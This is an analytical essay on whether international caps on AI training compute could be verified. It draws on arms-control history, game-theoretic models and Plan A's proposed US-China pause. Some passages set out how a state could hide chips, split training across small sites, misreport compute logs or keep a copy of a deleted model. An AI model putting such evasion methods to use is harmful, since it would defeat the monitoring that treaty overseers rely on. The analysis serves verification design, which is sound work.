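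The deal collapsed because the United States openly left it and Iran then openly broke its limits, not because of secret cheating. Inspectors measured the breaches as they happened, and better monitoring would not have kept the United States in. Iran might have hidden something, and according to the IAEA it had run a secret weapons programme until 2003, but nobody has shown that hidden work under the deal caused its collapse.

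Repeated-game theory is a poor guide here because it treats each state's payoffs as fixed, and an election brought in an American president who valued the deal less than his predecessor. An AI limit between the United States and China would have to survive several such changes, and it would need to make withdrawal slow or expensive. After Iran began breaking the limits, it needed more than a year to cut its breakout time to three or four months, partly because it had to reinstall centrifuges and rebuild its stockpile. A country that had capped training but kept its data centres busy serving customers could start a forbidden run on the day it withdrew.

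### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents except in types and quantities that have a peaceful or protective purpose. This wording can cover new organisms, but it makes legality depend on intent, since a laboratory may need a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine against it. A state that suspects a violation can consult the other parties or complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The Convention has a small support office in Geneva but, unlike the 1993 chemical weapons treaty, no inspectorate.

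The Soviet Union helped draft the Convention and was one of the three states that kept its official documents. During the 1970s it also built a huge secret biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it.

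Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, about 14 years after the Convention took effect, from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. A complaint to the Security Council would have been useless, since the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action against itself.

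From 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that inspections would put military and commercial secrets at risk without catching a determined violator, because biological work is easy to hide or to explain as legitimate. The talks collapsed, and the parties have not agreed on an inspection system since.

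The Convention has nevertheless lasted for half a century, and most members appear to comply. The United States had already abandoned its offensive biological weapons in 1969, partly because its nuclear arsenal gave it another way to deter an attack. That arsenal also let it tolerate the risk that other members would cheat. Governments would have less reason to tolerate uncertainty about compliance with an AI limit if they expected a country that broke it to gain a decisive advantage.

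### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

The American complaint in 2001, that inspections would reveal too little about violations and too much about everything else, is an example of a general problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states may forgo a deal that would save both sides the cost of arming because the access needed to verify it may also help the other side to attack. They point out that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, is incomplete because a state can prove that it is complying by giving the other side enough access to its territory.

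In their model, one state may arm and another monitors it. A deal must be transparent enough to deter secret arming. Suppose that a secret effort has a probability λ of succeeding in each period, and that monitors have a probability τ of catching it if it has not yet succeeded. Let G be what the cheating state gains if it succeeds rather than being punished, k the cost of the effort, and E the value created by the deal, which the cheat can lose. With δ again as the discount factor, the deal deters cheating if

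δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]E ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. The faster a state could break out, the more closely others must watch it. If we ignore k and δ and assume G is five times E, a secret effort with a 5 percent chance of success in each period must be caught at least 21 percent of the time. If the chance of success is 10 percent, monitors must catch it at least 44 percent of the time.

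The deal must also be secure. If inspections reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal, the other state will refuse the inspections. A deal is possible only if some level of access satisfies both conditions. Coe and Vaynman find that without the security problem, an acceptable deal would always exist, however strong the temptation to cheat.

Iraq is their most striking example. Saddam Hussein suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, yet he kept obstructing inspectors, who wanted access to his palaces and to the office that had hidden the programmes and also protected him from assassination. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

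Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in other negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They did not limit aircraft, because verification would have meant inspecting factories and revealing weak defences. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere inspections" of sites linked to intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections either. In 1987 the two governments agreed on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

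These cases were chosen by the researchers, so they show that the trade-off matters but not how often it is the main obstacle. The paper also argues that the trade-off explains why the Iran deal provided close monitoring of enrichment plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have gathered targets for a later war. Iran's recent behaviour fits this explanation. Its government told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, and said it feared that others would exploit its information (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). A state hiding a weapons programme might say the same, so refusals are hard to interpret.

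The theory does not explain the end of the Iran deal as well. Iran had accepted enough access to satisfy the inspectors, but the United States still left.

### What inspectors would learn at a data centre

Some features of AI data centres would make the trade-off less severe than it is for missiles or biological weapons. The largest sites use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can see them. Private companies own many of them and announce their locations, so an inspector who visits one to count chips learns little that would help an attacker. Enrichment plants share some of these advantages. Coe and Vaynman note that such plants are large, few and slow, while weapon design is easier to hide because it is small and looks like ordinary explosives testing.

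Finding out what the chips are doing would be more dangerous. The machines hold trained models, the code behind them and customers' private data. A rival government that copied a model would get much of what it might have hoped to gain by breaking the cap. Some data centres also serve armies and intelligence agencies, so an inspector could learn about military operations. Governments might therefore refuse access even if they were complying, and their refusals would look suspicious, as Saddam's did.

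Coe and Vaynman suggest three ways to ease the trade-off: a trusted third party, better remote sensing, and greater openness in the countries concerned. A third party that reported only whether a state was complying would solve the problem if both sides trusted it, but the CIA's infiltration of the Iraq inspections shows why they might not. A device that revealed only the size of a training run would be equivalent to the missile sensor. Aarne and Petrie describe verification chips meant to provide such evidence, but each government would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with them. Openness would help less, because far more is public about data centres in the United States than in China. The American government worried about the same imbalance with the Soviet Union.

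The trade-off would be most severe for limits on research. A few people can develop a better training method on a modest number of chips, and their work looks like any other programming. Inspectors could find this work only by reading a company's code and messages. A ban on such research would have much the same problem as the Biological Weapons Convention.

### A limit without a known end point

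The Iran negotiators could work backward from a target breakout time to a permitted number of centrifuges, because physicists can calculate how much uranium a bomb needs and how many centrifuges would produce it in a year. Nobody can do the same for AI, because no one knows how many FLOP it takes to train a system that could escape control or give its owner a decisive advantage. Training compute is therefore only a proxy for danger. Better methods also let developers train more capable systems with the same compute, so a cap set low enough to remain safe for years might stop a great deal of harmless work.

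The lack of an end point would also make violations harder to judge. When the IAEA found uranium enriched to 60 percent, governments could estimate how many weeks Iran was from having enough material for a bomb. If inspectors found a training run 20 percent above a cap, they could measure the violation but not how much closer it had brought the developer to a dangerous system. The injured government would have to decide whether to retaliate without knowing what danger it was trying to prevent.

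Removing the result of a violation would also be harder with AI than with uranium. Iran could dilute its enriched uranium or ship it abroad while inspectors weighed it, although its engineers kept what they had learned. A trained model is a file, so its developer could delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy.

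## A secret training run: how long it takes and how soon it is found

The Iran deal gave other governments most of a year to answer a violation. A limit on AI training faces the same test. It deters a secret violation only if

detection lag + reaction time < breakout time.

The reaction time is the time from discovery to an effective response, including confirming the evidence, persuading allies, and imposing sanctions or cutting off the project's chips. If detection and reaction together take longer than the breakout time, the response comes after the violator has won, and the severity of the promised penalty matters little.

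The detection lag depends partly on luck, so a government thinking of cheating would consider the odds. Suppose inspectors are as likely to find a hidden project in one month as in any other, and need m months on average. If B is the breakout time and A the reaction time, the chance that they find it early enough is

1 − e^(−(B − A)/m).

If inspectors take an average of six months to find a breakout and two months to react, they have an 81 percent chance of stopping one that takes 12 months, but only a 28 percent chance of stopping one that takes four. With Gan's payoffs, even a patient state cheats once its chance of success passes 68 percent, so these inspectors could uphold a limit if a breakout took a year but not if it took four months. Gan also models a pause in which the time available to respond to a secret advance falls from 12 months to less than six within two years.

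### How long a run takes

The length of a training run is

run time = total FLOP / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilization),

where utilization is the share of the chips' top speed that the run achieves. An H100 reaches about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in its coarsest training arithmetic, twice its speed in the more precise arithmetic behind the usual figure of 10¹⁵. At 50 percent utilization, each chip contributes 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.

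| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring for groups of chips as small as 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take two years to exceed the cap, which gives inspectors a reasonable chance of finding them. Ten thousand could exceed it in little more than a day.

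The formula slightly underestimates how long the violator would need, because utilization usually falls as a run grows. The chips spend more time waiting for one another, and breakdowns interrupt the work more often.

### What a violator gains by crossing the cap

A state that passed 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours would have broken the agreement without gaining much. GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by outside estimates, or about 20 times as much. The breakout time ends only when the violator has a system that gives it a decisive lead, which may take far more compute than the legal threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals whose strict caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

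A low cap gives the other parties more time to find a secret training run before it produces a dangerous system. If such a system needed 10²⁸ FLOP, a project with 10,000 H100s would break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on its second day and then need more than 30 years to finish. A project with a million H100s would need about four months. The 10²⁸ figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true one.

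A state could shorten a breakout by stealing the weights of a rival's model, the adjusted values that training produces, because it would then need only to train the finished model further. Scher and colleagues propose a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP for such further training, which 1,000 H100s would reach in 28 hours. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote Plan A, says in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that researchers still need to find out whether governments could tell early on that such theft was preventable.

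A state could also break the limit openly. If it expelled the inspectors and switched a million H100s from serving customers to a single training run, it would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 12 days. The Iran deal allowed 65 days just to restore sanctions. The AI Futures Project cites the researcher Tom Davidson's criticism that Plan A would accumulate "dry tinder", meaning a large stock of chips that owners could quickly turn to forbidden research if the agreement collapsed. Limiting the number of chips would reduce this danger but also restrict ordinary use of AI.

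### Three ways to lose control of chips

A secret run needs chips that inspectors are not watching, or not watching well enough. Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. They divide the enforcement of a compute cap into three sub-problems:

- **Escape:** the operators of a monitored site use its chips for forbidden work.
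- **Uncontrolled acquisition:** new chips leave the factory and never reach a monitored site.
- **Hidden capacity:** chips that existed before the agreement stay outside it.

Inspectors could watch the machines with tamper-proof cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, and repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If doubt remained, they could cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a system to be technically sufficient. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* also says that on-site inspectors could make unapproved runs "extremely difficult" to conduct unnoticed.

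Most of the subtler verification methods are not ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that the vast majority needed years of research first. Repeating declared work, for example, requires a data centre that both governments trust with their secrets. In December 2026, David (in Somerville) reached much the same conclusion in *Recent work on AI workload verification*. David writes that a treaty signed now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres reopen.

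Companies' records of how they use their chips would also contain errors. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job its chips perform, so that outsiders can see how much compute goes to research that makes models more capable. They argue that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough to show whether a company had cut such research from two-thirds of its compute to a fifth, but less reassuring under a strict cap. A company with a million H100s that misreported 6 percent of their work could hide the equivalent of 60,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 19 days.

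Koopmanschap and Barten think the risk of chips being acquired outside official controls is manageable, because only a few factories make advanced chips. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory or, in the worst case, halt production. Recent experience with American export controls is less encouraging. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000.

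These figures describe smuggling when one government tries to keep chips from another that wants them. Under a joint agreement, both governments would promise to stop the trade, and each could inspect the other's records. But the smuggled chips already exist, and their owners have good reason not to declare them. If an agreement took effect now, those chips would be part of the third sub-problem.

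Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden capacity would be the first of the three to defeat enforcement as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Inspectors can visit a known chip whatever the size of its site, but to find an unknown site they depend on traces that become fainter as the site gets smaller. The analysis covers only specialized AI chips, though consumer graphics chips could also contribute to a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that each government's controls work, and they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

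### Finding the building

A data centre turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so its cooling equipment can reveal it. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts. They fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but buildings that small rarely have the large cooling towers they need. One thousand H100s need only cooling equipment like that on hospitals and supermarkets. One hundred fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

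Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts. That figure rests on a single study by Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 built a program to recognize data centres in satellite images. The program identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. The sample was too small to show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection begins to fail. A better program, or an intelligence agency with sharper images, might find smaller sites. But nobody was trying to hide the data centres in the test. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried might hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to hide.

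Electricity records could help find a secret training run, because data centres use power steadily day and night while most businesses do not. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also have steady demand, and the number of candidates rises steeply as the search moves to smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s. These counts exclude other businesses with similar power use.

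Such results indicate what size of site inspectors could find, but the timeline test also depends on how soon they would find it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group uses free, frequent satellite images to date stages of construction, such as the clearing of land and the completion of roofs, as at the data centre that OpenAI and Oracle built in Abilene, Texas. A large data centre often takes a year or more to build, so observers could discover a new one before anybody installed the chips, which would end the detection lag before the run began.

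There is no such warning if the violator already has the chips and puts them in an existing building. A hidden stock of chips is work the violator has already done, like the uranium Iran enriched before the deal. Hiding chips is therefore most dangerous before an agreement takes effect, when no inspector is counting them.

### Finding the chips

Investigators can also start from sales records and trace where each chip went. Koopmanschap and Barten report two counts by Epoch AI, which cover 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI located the facilities housing 15 percent of them, but it looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments should be able to locate many more. It traced 15.7 million chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China, without identifying the owners, and the rest to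 small known companies and unknown buyers.

Inspectors who know who owns a chip may not know where it is, but they can ask the owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The AI Futures Project made a similar estimate for China alone, assuming a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before an agreement, and effective US enforcement. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, it gave an 80 percent chance that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without producing unambiguous evidence. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the United States would discover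 the project later.

To break out, a secret project would need compute for thousands of experiments as well as for its final run. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, would go about six times slower with a tenth of the compute, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to eight times. If another tenfold cut slowed it by the same factor, a project with a hundredth of the leader's compute would go 36 times slower, taking 18 years to do what the leader could do in six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, reports the group's own conclusion that a hidden project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

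This is the strongest argument that a secret run would fail, because even slow inspectors could find it in ten years. But the ten-year estimate depends heavily on what the secret project's compute is compared with. A single leading company might own a tenth of the world's AI chips. A project with 1.4 percent would have a seventh as much, and by the same rule it would go only about 4.6 times slower, finishing in a little over two years. The rule is a guess about a process that nobody has observed, and the AI Futures Project lists it among the questions that need more research.

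### A smaller run each year

Developers keep getting the same performance from less compute. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard was falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 3,300 in a year and 370 in three years. Over those three years the site's power demand would fall from 10 megawatts to less than half a megawatt, making it far too small for satellites to single out. A run that needs 100,000 chips today would fall below the 10,000-chip level in about two years, and one that needs a million would do so in about four. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so the same compute fits into a smaller building.

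Recent progress may be faster. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes "remarkable acceleration" over the past year or so in figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. The figures show how models' prediction error, or loss, has changed in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

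The acceleration doesn't translate directly into a new estimate to replace the threefold one, because lower loss can come from more compute as well as better methods. But the threefold figure now looks like a poor basis for a treaty meant to last several years. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, a run that now requires a million chips would need only 10,000 in two years.

One answer is to lower the cap as methods improve. This keeps the rule up to date but doesn't help detection, since inspectors must then look for ever smaller sites. Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested limiting perplexity, a measure calculated from the loss, until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Such a limit would not loosen as training became more efficient. Larsen and his co-authors think it would be good but worse than other ways of slowing development, partly because developers could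 manipulate it. They point out that a model could be extremely capable but never use the letter Z, and its perplexity would be high because ordinary text contains that letter. Inspectors would also need access to a model to measure its perplexity, so the limit would not help them find a secret project.

Plan A would instead let companies grow mainly by using more chips, while tightly restricting research into better algorithms. A secret project can copy published methods but not chips, so this kind of growth widens the gap between the legal projects and the hidden one. The restrictions would require monitoring research itself, which is harder to verify than compute. Even with them, the AI Futures Project does not expect the arrangement to last indefinitely. As Astral Codex Ten explains, once developers could train a dangerous system on a university laboratory's equipment, anyone might be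 hiding enough chips, and an agreement between governments that distrust each other would stop working.

### Training spread over many sites

A violator might not need one large site, because developers can spread a training run over several data centres that each do part of the work and regularly exchange updates. This slows training, since links between cities carry much less data than the cables inside a building, but engineers keep reducing how much data the sites need to send. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. An agreement that exempted sites below some modest size would leave a gap that violators could use.

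They suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of each group of chips. The chips in a group of 128, for example, could exchange data freely with each other but have only a slow connection to the outside. That connection would be fast enough to send answers to customers but too slow for a large training run spread over many groups. Inspectors could install the limits on chips at declared sites, but not on chips they had not found.

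More sites also give inspectors more chances to discover the run. If each of 20 sites independently has a 5 percent chance of discovery during the breakout, inspectors have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that one such discovery could expose the rest, because inspectors might find evidence at that site linking it to the others. MIRI, a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, considers it "highly unlikely" that a violator could keep such a network secret.

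Spreading out helps the violator much only if the chance of finding each site falls faster than its size. If halving a site halves its chance of discovery, the violator gains almost nothing, because there are twice as many sites. But if satellites can't detect data centres below some size under 10 megawatts, splitting a 10-megawatt site in two may cut each half's chance of discovery by much more than half, which would help a good deal. MIRI's confidence therefore needs support from sources other than satellites.

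### Whistleblowers, records and intelligence

A secret project leaves evidence besides heat and buildings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, including a group for detecting covert projects. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) point out that data centres contain many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a site the buyer had not declared. They propose combining these records with satellite images, news reports and social media posts, and sending inspectors to suspicious sites. Inspectors would also check declared data centres for hidden rooms.

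Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on following the chips, because supply chains are narrow and secret buildings may be hard to find. Inspectors could begin by counting the chips at declared sites and installing cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Servers around the world could estimate a new chip's approximate location by sending it signals and timing its replies, which take longer from farther away. The method works only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies each chip. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, reports that American policymakers are increasingly interested in using such location checks against smuggling. The checks would do little about older chips that lack the necessary protections.

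Whistleblowers could reveal a project however small its building. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are likely to be effective and can expose many kinds of violation. But they may be slow. Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, had existed for about 15 years before a defector revealed its scale. If 30,000 people worked there throughout that period, there was one such disclosure for every 450,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a project with 1,000 staff would probably stay secret for centuries.

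AI researchers should be easier to reach than Soviet weapons scientists. Many publish their work, change employers and have colleagues abroad, who might notice if they disappeared into a government project. An agreement could also protect and reward people who came forward. These advantages might greatly raise the rate, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher to expose a project of 1,000 people within a year or so.

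Intelligence agencies might improve the odds of detection by combining all these methods with intercepted communications and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten say public information does not show how small a site the agencies could find. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more optimistic about verification in general. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technical and political difficulties and still found that many AI agreements appear verifiable without speculative new technology. Some would work with existing hardware, while others would need major investment first.

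### How much proof is enough

Discovery often begins with a suspicion, which governments need time to confirm. An unexplained shipment of cooling equipment might justify an inspection but would rarely justify an embargo. The AI Futures Project's estimate of how much compute China could hide counts compute as hidden if it leaves no unambiguous evidence, so the United States might strongly suspect a project well before it could prove anything to others. Governments would then take longest to react to the smallest and best-hidden projects, which would also take longest to find.

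Negotiators faced the same difficulty in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides argued over how many inspections to allow each year (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The Soviet Union offered three, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation.

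With the same seven inspections a year, inspectors searching for secret data centres would need almost 50 years to visit 335 sites, the low estimate of how many data centres exceed 10 megawatts. So they would have to choose targets using chip records, informants and satellite images, and the agreement would have to specify how much evidence justified a visit.

The negotiators of the 1963 treaty gave up on banning all nuclear tests and left out underground ones, the only kind they could not verify from a distance. A comparable AI agreement would limit only training runs too large to hide, and it would cover fewer of the dangerous runs each year as developers learned to train with less compute.

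## A verified pause between the United States and China, tested in a model

Even when inspectors can find a secret project, an agreement will fail if the inspections are a greater burden than the agreement is worth, or if a government would cheat in the hope of not being caught. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan tests both conditions for a pause like the one in Plan A, the slowdown that the AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to negotiate.

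### What Plan A asks of the two governments

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes year by year how the US and Chinese governments might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its members do not think people can prevent superintelligence, but think they can slow it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They put the chance of anything like the plan happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan.

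In the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)*, an online digest, explains that all new training stops at first, probably because inspectors can confirm that data centres are only serving customers. Training resumes after long negotiations, by which time both governments have declared their AI chips and inspectors have counted them and begun auditing the data centres. Factories send new chips only to licensed customers, and owners move existing chips to audited sites, which Astral Codex Ten calls "whitesites". Companies train stronger models there under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. When AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, the companies stop developing stronger systems and use the ones they have to work on controlling their successors. Development restarts in 2040.

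Companies would also have to publish what they do in their research clusters, including their training methods, although their dealings with customers would stay private. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly audits because a laboratory could break the rules between visits, and an auditor might mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research. Rival companies could read continuous public logs and would have the skill and motive to raise an alarm.

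The group does not want the slowdown to last much longer than the 11 years between the agreement in 2029 and the restart in 2040. Astral Codex Ten points out that arms control agreements collapse, as New START and the Iran deal did, and that a hidden project becomes more dangerous with time. The group estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so an 11-year slowdown leaves little margin. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, and Lifland and colleagues also suggest starting at home.

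### What happens after a breach

Companies would keep buying chips throughout the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster than the one it had prevented. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. Plan A addresses this through what Kokotajlo calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing. This would return both roughly to where they began.

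Kokotajlo suggests two ways to do this and would use both. Chipmakers could build new chips that stop working without a regular code from the rival government. The United States could also put its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could put its own in Canada, so that in a crisis each could seize the other's sites without attacking the other's home territory. The staff would probably wreck the machines before giving them up, but that would also put the chips out of use. Kokotajlo would accept other host countries and expects several to volunteer in return for money or influence.

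A government that destroyed its rival's chips could expect to lose its own. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, suggested that China might therefore break the agreement and bet that the United States would not wreck its own economy to punish it. Kokotajlo wants the punishment to damage the punisher too, so that governments use it only to stop something worse and settle smaller disputes with tariffs and ordinary diplomacy. He conceded that the threat might fail when the danger was real but moderate. A new American president might decide that there was now a safe route to superintelligence, and other governments might doubt that it was safe without being frightened enough to destroy the data centres.

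In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critic objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the scenario's own example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while in use. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The critic doubts that either government would put its economy at a rival's mercy on those terms. The critic also thinks nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles in flight, whereas experts would argue about whether a line of AI research was dangerous.

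One of the plan's authors replied that the group would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone designed one, and that even the loose version would be better than no agreement. That may be true, but it does not address the critic's doubt about whether governments would sign. Governments would be accepting a definite new vulnerability in exchange for protection against a danger they might not yet believe in.

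### How a follower catches a leader that has stopped

Gan's model has a leader and a follower, which most readers will take to be the United States and China. The follower is six months behind. If the leader stopped and the follower secretly carried on, the follower would take 12 months to catch up in the model, rather than the six one might expect.

The follower advances partly by its own research and partly by copying the leader. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as there is less left to copy. Call the gap G, the follower's own research speed a, and the share that copying closes each month b. If a and b stay constant, the follower draws level after

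ln(1 + bG/a) / b

months. Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower starts by closing 16.7 of them a month, fast enough to finish in six months if it could keep that up. About 13.3 of the 16.7 come from copying and 3.4 from its own research. After six months it still has 31 units to go, and its speed has fallen to about 7.5 units a month. It needs another six months to cover the rest.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. The AI Futures Project proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months, and Gan calculated how much of the follower's progress must come from copying for both figures to hold. For a six-month lead, the share is 80 percent in the simple version above and 81 percent in the full model, in which compute grows and research speeds up. It would be 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured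 the true share, though Kokotajlo thinks much Chinese progress comes from copying American work.

### How much monitoring is enough

If the leader detects the follower cheating early enough, it can restart its own programme before the follower catches up. The leader's response window, w, is therefore the catch-up time minus any delay in restarting. If inspectors would find a secret project f times a month on average, the chance that they find it within w months is 1 − e^(−fw).

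A state that cheats gets the racing payoff R if inspectors find it in time and the breakout payoff T if they do not. Complying, which pays C, is at least as good when

C ≥ e^(−fw) · T + (1 − e^(−fw)) · R,

and this rearranges to

f ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)].

With Gan's payoffs (T = 3.2, C = 2.5 and R = 1.0), ξ is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. A 12-month window then requires 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. At that rate, the chance of finding a secret project within the window is only 32 percent.

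A system this weak can deter cheating because a government that cheats has more to lose than to gain. If inspectors find its project in time, its payoff is 1.5 lower than if it had complied, and if they don't, its payoff is 0.7 higher. A 32 percent chance of losing 1.5 cancels a 68 percent chance of gaining 0.7. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Deterrence at this level works only on a government that values the outcomes as Gan assumes and calculates the odds correctly. A cautious rival would want better protection. Cutting the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent would require inspectors to be six times as likely to find a project in any given month.

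Both governments must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. If each unit of f costs a country η, it will join only if C − ηf is at least R, so f can be no more than (C − R) / η. Gan sets η at 27, which gives a maximum of 0.056 findings a month. Cooperation is then possible only if

ξ / w ≤ (C − R) / η,

and with these numbers the window must be at least 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window. At the start of the pause, monitoring costs each country 0.86 out of the 1.5 that it gains from cooperating. The system that a cautious rival would want costs 5.2, more than three times the whole gain.

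### The window gets shorter

During a pause the two countries stop developing stronger models but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the pace of research. After two years of compliance the follower is as far behind as before, but it has 16 times as many chips and can do its own research four times as fast. If it starts cheating then, it catches up much faster than if it had cheated from the start.

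| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Slowest average detection that still deters | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 months | 0.70 |

Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months, but in the model the window reaches the critical length in month 18.9. Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

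Because the window shrinks during the pause, a fixed standard for detection is also unsafe. Inspectors who took ten months to find a secret project would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but more than a month too late if it began in month 12.

How long cooperation lasts depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and the speed of the response. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8, and the 36-month pause in Gan's example would then end before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring cost twice as much, no agreement could start. A one-month delay in responding to a finding would end cooperation at month 14.8 instead of 18.9. A two-month delay, about as long as the Iran deal allowed for restoring sanctions, would end it at month 10.9. Cooperation would also end at month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months instead of six.

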